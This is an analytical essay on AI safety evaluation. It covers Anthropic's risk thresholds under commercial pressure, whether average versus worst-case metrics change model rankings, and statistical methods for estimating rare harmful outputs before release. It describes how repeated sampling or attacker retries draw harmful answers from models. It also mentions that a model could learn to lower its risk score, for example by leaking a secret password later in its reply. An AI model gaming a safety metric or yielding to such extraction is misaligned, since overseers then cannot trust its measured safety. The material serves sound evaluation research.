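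Suppose the probability of a doubling in July was 30%. A company that waits until a doubling is more likely than not is using a cost-loss ratio of 0.5, like a weather forecaster who announces only the more likely outcome. If the protective measures are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, a 30% probability is more than enough to justify them.

The measures Anthropic plans at this threshold are probably undemanding in that sense. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for concerning behaviour by staff or AI systems, and assess models' alignment systematically. Anthropic also wants its own tests to find more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. None of these measures requires it to stop developing new models. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to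 following them unilaterally. We therefore can't infer from its declaration how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it paused development.

### Judgement under commercial pressure

The main objection to relying on judgement is that the person judging may have a great deal of money at stake. A developer that sets no threshold in advance can always decide that the evidence is reassuring enough to release the model.

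Anthropic's August risk report gives some support to this worry. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording accurately summarised the central estimate, but it did not show that the company might plausibly have crossed its own threshold already.

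An earlier report, from February 2026, had a more basic problem. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR doubted the report's survey evidence because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automated research. Nine months later, Anthropic said it expected this to happen.

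Outsiders have limited means of checking these judgements. METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. Keeping such methods secret may well be good for safety, but it is also good for business, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell which reason mattered more.

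Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. They also say that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work.

Anthropic was also preparing to go public. In its November 17 filing, it planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth about $60 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the first version of the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, a long pause would be extraordinarily expensive for Anthropic, and its cost-loss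 ratio for pausing would be far above society's.

None of this proves that commercial pressure changed a release decision, and some of the evidence suggests it did not. While trying to sell its shares, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. Zinner found that the warnings had become franker with each version. On October 26, the company wrote that it might fail to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. Securities law probably encouraged this frankness, since investors can sue over risks that a company conceals. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing new and sometimes alarming information in August that it did not have to disclose.

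A fixed metric would not remove the pressure, because somebody still has to choose the metric, the baseline and the threshold. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that wanted a particular answer could find a defensible calculation to support it. But numbers do make the judgement easier to challenge. METR could criticize the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" because it had the figures to calculate 1.97.

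Developers could make such challenges easier without publishing their secrets. Before testing a model, a developer could state the probability of serious harm above which it would hold the model back, along with the costs and losses it had assumed. Outside reviewers with access to the confidential evidence could then report whether their own estimate exceeded that probability. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but could see whether the developer had followed its rule.

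## Does the choice of metric change the decision?

If the same system ranked first on every reasonable metric, a developer could use whichever metric took the least compute. Few researchers have tested whether this is true of AI safety evaluations. In the clearest comparison for language models, average and tail scores give almost the same ranking. Forecasters have much more evidence because they eventually learn what happened, and their rankings change more often when the metric changes.

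### Average and worst-case scores for language models

*SHARP* is a good test because Abhishek and colleagues built it to show that averages hide a language model's worst behaviour. Eleven models, all from before 2026, answered 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges, who were not told which model had written an answer, rated it from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The four ratings combine into a harm score H:

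H = 1 − (1 − bias) × (1 − unfairness) × (1 − ethical problems) × (1 − unreliability)

Abhishek and colleagues then convert H to −ln(1 − H), which spreads out the scores close to 1. The table compares each model's mean on this scale with its CVaR, the mean over its worst 5% of prompts. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Model | Mean, all prompts | Rank | Mean, worst 5% | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
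| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1 | 1.689 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 2 | 3.782 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3 | 3.499 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 4 | 3.868 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 5 | 3.895 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 6 | 4.519 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 7 | 5.286 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 8 | 5.735 | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 9 | 5.988 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 10 | 7.934 | 10 |
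| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 11 | 8.397 | 11 |

Ranking the models by the mean and by the tail score gives the same order for 54 of the 55 pairs. The exception is an adjacent pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which differ by only 3% on the mean and 8% on the tail score, so the swap may well be chance.

Abhishek and colleagues argue that tail scores separate the models much more than averages do. This is true of the absolute range, which is 6.7 for the tail score and 2.0 for the mean, but not of the ratio. The highest tail score is about 5 times the lowest, while the highest mean is about 14 times the lowest. As an example of models that look similar on average, they compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large, whose tail scores are more than three times as high as Claude's. But their means are about eight times as high. Every pair of models whose tail scores differ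 by more than a factor of two has means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

Neither kind of range accounts for noise. In the paper's statistical tests, the tail score distinguished 80% of the pairs, and a comparison using the scores on all 901 prompts distinguished 87%. The two tests work differently, so the gap between these percentages means little, but the results don't support the claim that the tail separates models better.

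We can draw only limited conclusions from the agreement, because the mean in *SHARP* already gives extra weight to severe answers. An answer with an H of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, while one with an H of 0.99 adds 4.6, almost seven times as much. The mean is therefore closer to an expected loss than to a failure rate, and a simple count of bad answers might have ranked the models differently.

The choice of judges had a larger effect than the choice between mean and tail. Removing GPT-5.1 left the tail ranking unchanged, but removing either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the order of three pairs. Both were also among the models tested.

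A model can also have the same rank on both measures and still be accepted under one and rejected under the other. Suppose one developer accepts models with a mean of at most 1.25, and another accepts models with a tail score of at most 5. The first would release gpt-oss-120b and the second would reject it, although it ranks seventh on both measures. The second developer could get the same result by using the mean with a limit of 1. For these eleven models, the choice of limit matters far more than the choice of measure. The exception is when a developer sets a tail limit between 3.5 and 3.78, which means accepting Gemini 1.5 Pro and rejecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Claude has a slightly lower mean.

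### Forecasts that change places

Murphy diagrams plot decision loss at every cost-loss ratio, so they show which of two forecasts is better at each ratio. Loveday and colleagues drew them for next-day thunderstorm forecasts over the seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. Meteorologists at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology make the official forecasts by adjusting an automated forecast by hand. The official forecasts had a better Brier score than the automated ones and were at least as good for most users, but they were worse for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.22 and 0.29. An event organizer with a ratio of 0.4 should use the official forecast, but one with a ratio of 0.25 would have done better with the automated one.

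Loveday and colleagues trace the problem to the meteorologists' habit of capping forecasts just below 30%, where the bureau's outlook changes from "possible" to "likely". The automated forecasts tended to be too high, so the cap helped users who act at 30% or more, but not a user who acts at 28%, who would still take precautions at a capped forecast of 29%. The meteorologists also raised some forecasts to 30% when rain was likely, so that a thunderstorm icon would appear, and this probably gave the same user extra false alarms. The official forecasts' advantage was statistically significant at thresholds of 9.5% and between 30% and 53%.

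Crossing curves need not affect the choice of the best system. In the solar-flare comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the American forecasts came first and the Belgian ones second on the Brier score, log loss and the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions, so a user free to choose any of the four systems would pick the American forecasts on all three scores. Only the last two places depended on the score. The Korean forecasts did better than those from Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score (0.184 against 0.193) but worse on log loss (infinite against 0.587). Dublin did better at cost-loss ratios up to about 0.3, and the Korean agency did better above 0.5. The Korean probabilities were well calibrated but poor at distinguishing days with flares from days without, while Dublin's were better at distinguishing them but less well calibrated.

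Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, tested whether good calibration carries over to decisions. They took a year of probability forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and from ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model, and simulated European users who always chose the action with the lowest expected cost. Farmers decided whether to protect crops from frost, authorities decided whether to protect people from heat, and wind-farm operators decided how much power to promise. For each decision, Raeth and Ludwig compared the cost that the forecast led the user to expect with the cost that followed:

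cost gap = |expected cost − observed cost|

On standard measures, the two models forecast temperature about equally well. For the frost decision, the AI model had the smaller cost gap for plants that die only at low temperatures, but its advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive plants. It also did better on heat decisions when the dangerous temperature was high. For wind power one day ahead, the AI model had slightly worse forecast scores but led to slightly lower costs.

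A forecast with a smaller cost gap can still lead to a worse decision. A forecast that leads a farmer to expect a cost of 6 and incur 6 has no gap, but the farmer would save money with one that leads them to expect 3 and incur 5, even though its gap is 2. The rankings by observed cost showed a similar but weaker pattern for heat, and for wind power the two rankings sometimes disagreed. Raeth and Ludwig also found no published cost functions, so they had to invent their own, and they checked each model against a different record of the weather. The study is good evidence that small changes to a task can reverse a ranking, but weaker evidence of how much money the choice of model would save.

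Raeth and Ludwig suspect that overall scores and decision scores agree more when a decision uses the whole forecast and penalizes errors similarly throughout. That would explain why the differences were smaller for wind power than for frost protection. Frost protection depends on the forecast near one critical temperature, whereas an operator promising power needs good forecasts across the whole range of wind speeds.

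### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They often have lower average errors than physics-based models, but whether they also forecast extremes better depends strongly on the score. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The 2020 data included 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, counting every location and time separately.

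Over all cases on land, two of the three AI models forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three forecast wind better at nearly all of them. On record-breaking events alone, HRES beat every AI model at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

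Selecting cases by their outcome favours models that predict extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better. But a comparison using other scores on a later year had a different result.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three AI models on the same forecasts and records from 2022, changing only the score. HRES was generally the best when they counted errors only on observed records. When they used a squared error that emphasizes values beyond the old record and penalizes false alarms, HRES was the worst at longer lead times, and the AI model Aurora was generally the best.

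The first score does not penalize false alarms, which would suit a user whose protection was free (a cost-loss ratio of zero). The second penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of the old record and equally far from it. That weighting would suit a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.75. Few people who worry about record heat have a ratio near 0.75, and none has a ratio of zero.

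The table shows the decision loss for record heat at more realistic ratios, per 100 observed records, calculated from the miss and false-alarm rates that Biegert and colleagues report.

| Model | Misses | False alarms | Loss at C/L = 0.05 | Loss at C/L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47 | 99 | 49.5L | 72.9L |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70 | 30 | 67.9L | 49.9L |
| Aurora (AI) | 73 | 11 | 70.1L | 42.2L |
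| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82 | 18 | 78.4L | 49.9L |

HRES is the best of the four for a user with a ratio of 0.05 and the worst for a user with a ratio of 0.5. It beats Aurora below a ratio of about 0.23 for heat, and below about 0.33 for cold and wind. These figures pool forecasts made one to ten days ahead, so the ratio at which Aurora overtakes HRES may differ at any single lead time.

The table also assumes that users take each forecast at face value. If record heat often arrives when Aurora forecasts a temperature just below the record, a cautious user can learn to take precautions on those days too. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), by Biegert, Allen and colleagues, applies this idea to weather from 2020. It uses what followed each model's forecasts to convert every forecast into probabilities for a range of outcomes, then scores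 those probabilities. The models' ranking hardly changed between ordinary thresholds and record-breaking ones, and GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time.

This is strong evidence that average performance and performance on extremes can agree. However, the analysis measures what users could get from the forecasts after correcting them, and the researchers fitted the corrections to the same year they scored. When they instead based corrections for HRES and Pangu-Weather on 2018 and 2019, the 2020 ranking was largely the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The comparison of 2022 forecasts also supports this, since it found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. Much of the disagreement between metrics may therefore disappear for users who recalibrate, but someone who acts on the raw forecasts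 still has to choose between misses and false alarms.

Newer AI models produce probabilities themselves. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat in 2022. Three days ahead, the better AI model, WeatherNext 2, scored 25% better than the ensemble overall and 24% better on the Brier score for record heat. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, against 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. On this evidence, a user would choose the AI model whether or not extremes were the main concern.

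Wessel and colleagues also found that the ranking can depend on which weather dataset is treated as correct. One standard dataset contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and another contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models' advantage was clear on the first dataset and inconsistent on the second. The AI models also did better when forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Safety evaluators face a similar problem when judges disagree about which responses are harmful, and changing the metric does not solve it.

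Even a correct record of outcomes may leave out some costs. In *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) extended relative economic value to include losses that build up over successive misses and the decline in trust after repeated false alarms. In cities exposed to costly weather, the value of AI and physics-based forecasts depended on whether the calculation included these effects.

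### An audit of 155 apparent conflicts

In *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, Kim (2026) audited cases where the best forecaster did not seem to produce the best decisions. Each case combined a set of forecasting models with a fixed rule for acting on their forecasts, such as sending alerts for the highest risks. Kim measured how useful the resulting actions were, minus a penalty for switching between actions. In 155 of 362 cases (43%), the model with the best forecast score did not lead to the most useful actions.

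None of the 155 met Kim's standard for certifying a conflict. Each had to pass four checks in order:

| Requirement | Conflicts that failed | Conflicts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The best forecaster also gives the best decisions when switching is free | 96 | 59 |
| The result does not depend on a near-tie | 2 | 57 |
| The confidence interval for the loss excludes zero | 32 | 25 |
| The conflict recurs often enough across repeated tests | 25 | 0 |

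Kim used the first check to isolate conflicts caused by switching costs, so it removed 96 cases in which the forecast score and the decisions favoured different models even when switching was free. Those cases are as relevant as the rest to whether the choice of metric matters. But the audit ran no further checks on a case after it failed one, so it does not establish how many of the 96 were more than ties or chance.

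The evidence for the other 59 conflicts is weak, but that does not mean the metrics agree. Kim kept these conflicts for further review and warns that the audit does not rule out the risk. The standard is also hard to meet with little data. When Kim reduced the data behind conflicts that had already passed, none passed again with 20 or fewer repetitions, and some began to pass only at about 30. The standard does guard well against false claims, since none of 400 tests with randomly assigned winners passed.

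In a separate test, one conflict did meet the standard. The task was to choose 249 traffic alerts at a time from hourly forecasts. A model that reacted quickly to recent changes had the best forecast score and gave the best decisions when switching carried no penalty. But its forecasts changed often, so when switching was penalized, a smoother model gave better decisions in all 100 repetitions. The forecast score could not reflect this penalty because each forecast was scored separately.

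### When rankings diverge

If one of two systems that give yes-or-no warnings has M fewer misses than the other but F more false alarms, their loss curves cross at

c = M/(M + F)

The system with fewer misses is better below this ratio. Some curves never cross. On record heat, for example, Aurora had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than Pangu-Weather, so no user should prefer Pangu-Weather's raw forecasts.

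When the curves do cross, choosing by a metric leads to the wrong choice for users whose ratio is on the other side of the crossing from the metric's. Choosing by accuracy, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.5, would favor Aurora over HRES for record heat. A user with a ratio of 0.2 would lose only 6% more by using Aurora, because 0.2 is close to the crossing at 0.23. A user with a ratio of 0.05 would lose 42% more. The choice of metric therefore matters most for users with extreme cost ratios, and the ratio is usually very low for severe harms.

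Rankings can also differ because systems make different kinds of errors. In *SHARP*, the worst 5% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed less severe bias than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.63 against 0.74) but more severe problems with unreliable information (0.70 against 0.66). A recruitment firm might reasonably choose Claude and a medical advice service might choose Gemini, although Claude has better overall mean and tail scores.

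Most of the models in *SHARP* did not differ in this way. Models with more bias generally also had more of the other three problems, which helps explain why the mean and the tail score agreed so well. A model that is usually harmless but fails catastrophically once in 100,000 answers would break that pattern, and testing it on 901 prompts would have less than a 1% chance of revealing the failure.

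## Can rare, severe failures be measured before release?

A metric that suits the decision is useless if nobody can estimate it. Expected loss, net benefit and CVaR all depend on how often the worst failures happen, but testers may never see one. If they don't, they have to work out how strongly that result suggests such failures are rare.

### Clean results

Let p be the share of requests on which a model fails. The model passes a single request with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent requests with probability

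(1 − p)ⁿ

Kaur calculates this probability for tests of various sizes.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

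The eight public test suites that Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. That is usually enough to produce at least one failure in a model that fails 1% of the time, but a model that fails once in 100,000 requests will almost always complete a suite without failing.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a clean test. If p were high, a clean result would have been unlikely, so testers can look for the value of p at which its probability falls to 5%:

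(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 clean prompts, the exact limit is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 requests. For 2,100 clean prompts, it is 0.14%.

Whether 0.57% is low enough depends on the costs. An operator can drop a safeguard that acts on single requests if p is below C/L, and a clean test puts the upper limit below C/L once

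n > 3L/C

If human review costs $1 and a failure costs $100, 300 clean requests are enough. If a failure costs $1 million, the operator needs three million. A release decision can require even more testing, because a single catastrophe in N uses may be enough to cause the harm. The chance of that is about N × p, where p is the chance of a catastrophe per use, so a developer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.02 would need about 150 clean tests for every planned use. This standard is cautious, since the true rate may be far below the upper limit.

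Under Kaur's release rule, a developer who already has good reason to trust the model needs less evidence. The table shows how many requests without a failure would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a given factor, if an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Unsafe model's failure rate | Odds fall 2-fold | Odds fall 10-fold | Odds fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
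| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

These numbers would be about half as large if an acceptable model never failed. Kaur uses 100,000 independent prompts as an example of the largest feasible test. At a failure rate of 0.001%, a test of that size with no failures could not halve the odds. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

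When failures are rare, testers learn more from seeing one than from seeing none. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 0.1%, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.77, while one failure multiplies them by 1.54. At lower rates, the first factor approaches 1, so a clean result provides almost no evidence, while the second approaches 2. A reproducible failure also proves that the model is capable of the harmful behaviour, which no number of refusals can rule out.

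### Near-duplicate prompts

These calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial. In practice, people often build a test by writing a few dozen templates and rewording each one many times. As with several questions about the same passage, the extra versions add less information than new prompts would. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

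Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Every prompt counts in full when ρ is 0, and each family counts as a single prompt when ρ is 1. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 2% instead of 0.57%. The 100-fold shift at a failure rate of 0.01% would then take about 313,000 prompts instead of 92,097. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the families when the correlation is large.

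Testers also have to decide what to count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the failure rate is probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to every prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience. Testing with human attackers raises a similar problem. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, they count together as one attempt. A second attempt means starting again, preferably with a different expert.

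### Extrapolating from near-failures

A pass-or-fail test discards information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures that the test was too small to contain. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test input, estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour.
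2. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the inputs scored at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the logarithm of the share on one axis and the score on the other.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs expected after release, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

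The first step is possible even for tiny probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, so a developer can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without seeing the model give it. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study floods and record temperatures. In many distributions, the highest values become rarer at a roughly constant exponential rate.

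Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the elicitation probability is 0.1% for the riskiest input and 0.0001% for the tenth riskiest. If the ten points lie on a line, the forecast is as follows.

| Share of inputs at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | −2.63 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | −1.93 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2% | −1.24 | Forecast |
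| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | −0.55 | Forecast |

The model would almost certainly pass this test, yet the forecast is that a release with 100,000 inputs will include one that succeeds about 18% of the time. To get the probability that the release rule needs, the developer combines the forecast probabilities of all n inputs:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single input is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

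Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model that needs more protection.

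Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 requests, were wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 20. With that error, when the forecast is 0.05%, the true chance might be 1%, which is still below a cost-loss ratio of 2%. When the forecast is 0.5%, the true chance might be 10%, which is above the ratio, so the developer couldn't safely act on the forecast. The method is therefore most useful when the forecast is far from the cost-loss ratio.

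Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact answer, although many other wordings would be just as harmful. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test, in which they sampled repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. They also assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the test.

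### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Even if the requests come from the same source, a small test may contain none of the most dangerous kind. Suppose one input in 10,000 is in a language the developer forgot about, and the model fails on 90% of these. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary inputs, and the line fitted to them may give the 18% forecast in the table above. But 100,000 inputs will include about ten in the forgotten language, and the model will fail on about nine. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the ordinary inputs carry no information about the rare ones.

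Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this error and two others. A missing kind of input always makes the forecast too low. The ten highest scores in a small test are partly luck, which typically makes the forecast too high when the rarity of each score is estimated in the usual way. If the true relationship is a curve, the forecast can be too high or too low.

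An earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described overestimation as typical, which would be reassuring for safety. But when Schwarzer and Niekum took real messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues generated their requests for each substance from a single instruction, so those requests were probably more alike than real users' messages.

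Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. They also block adjustments that would raise an input's risk score. Without that restriction and with a fixed split, the forecasts improved because the model became less safe, and the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

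In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary training to reduce leaks reduced it less than 6-fold. In the other experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. Training reduced the squared error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training to perform the task well. Because these errors are squared, the forecasts became about eight times as accurate in the first experiment and about four times as accurate in the second.

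The 60-fold figure matters less for release decisions than it seems to, because both kinds of training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and no release decision depends on the exact size of a risk that small. A gentler version of the method, which changes the model as little as possible, is more relevant because it leaves risks large enough to need forecasting. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the forecast's squared error 3.2-fold, so the typical error shrank by a little less than half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

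A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. But they trained only fairly small models and tested them on the same kinds of input used in training. The method needs a large training set that includes the rare kinds of input, so it can't protect a developer against a kind that nobody thought to collect.

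### Estimating rare answers

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can get thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five openly available models. They compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 random ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
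|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so its mistakes may have inflated the figures in the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the judge was better than that. If it was equally reliable for every model, it wrongly flagged at most about one harmless answer in 50,000, far too few to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

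Rare harmful answers matter more when an attacker can keep trying. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If the operator closes the account after 100 attempts, that chance falls to 1%.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the model in which harmful answers are much more common, then give each answer a weight:

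weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability from the altered copy

Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of an answer. The estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original would probably have found no harmful ones. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

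This could make the first step of the extrapolation method more realistic, since developers could estimate the chance of any harmful answer rather than of one exact wording. Angell and colleagues tried something similar with 25 rewordings of each request. They measured the risk for 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the worst risks among the rest. However, if they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both groups, which makes the prediction much easier than predicting the risk of new kinds of requests.

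Ordinary rewordings, not meant to trick the model, sometimes changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This complicates the advice about near-duplicates, because testers can't assume that a family of similar prompts counts as one prompt and have to measure how strongly the results are correlated.

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores on a conventional safety test could fail at substantially different rates when given the same prompts many times. Broadwater cautions that repeated answers from one service may be correlated, which would make the rates less certain than they appear.

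Importance sampling requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside evaluators usually lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, and a tester can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample. For example, if one answer in ten is long, one in ten of those is very long, and so on for four steps, the final event has a one in 10,000 probability.

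Eshra and colleagues applied this method to answers that run too long or keep repeating themselves, which waste computing power but are not otherwise dangerous. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would exceed 20,000 tokens (word fragments) about once in 3,000 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number of prompts would have found only about one case. In four cases where they compared the method with direct sampling, the results agreed well, but they do not claim it is accurate for much rarer events.

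The prompts in that study came from an artificial distribution, and switching to another changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are not failure rates in real use. A developer could use them to compare two models on the same artificial prompts or to check whether a fix worked, but should not enter them into the cost-loss rule as p.

### From test prompts to real use

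The same caution applies to any test whose prompts differ from real requests. Let s be the share of real requests of kinds that the test left out. The failure rate in use is then

(1 − s) × rate on tested kinds + s × rate on other kinds

A test without failures limits only the failure rate for the kinds of request it covers. After 520 prompts without a failure, that rate is probably below 0.57%, but the rate for other kinds of request could be as high as 100%. If 1% of real requests are of those other kinds, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is about 1.6%, and more prompts of the same kinds can't bring it below 1%. At that point, the developer would do better to look for missing kinds of request than to enlarge the test.

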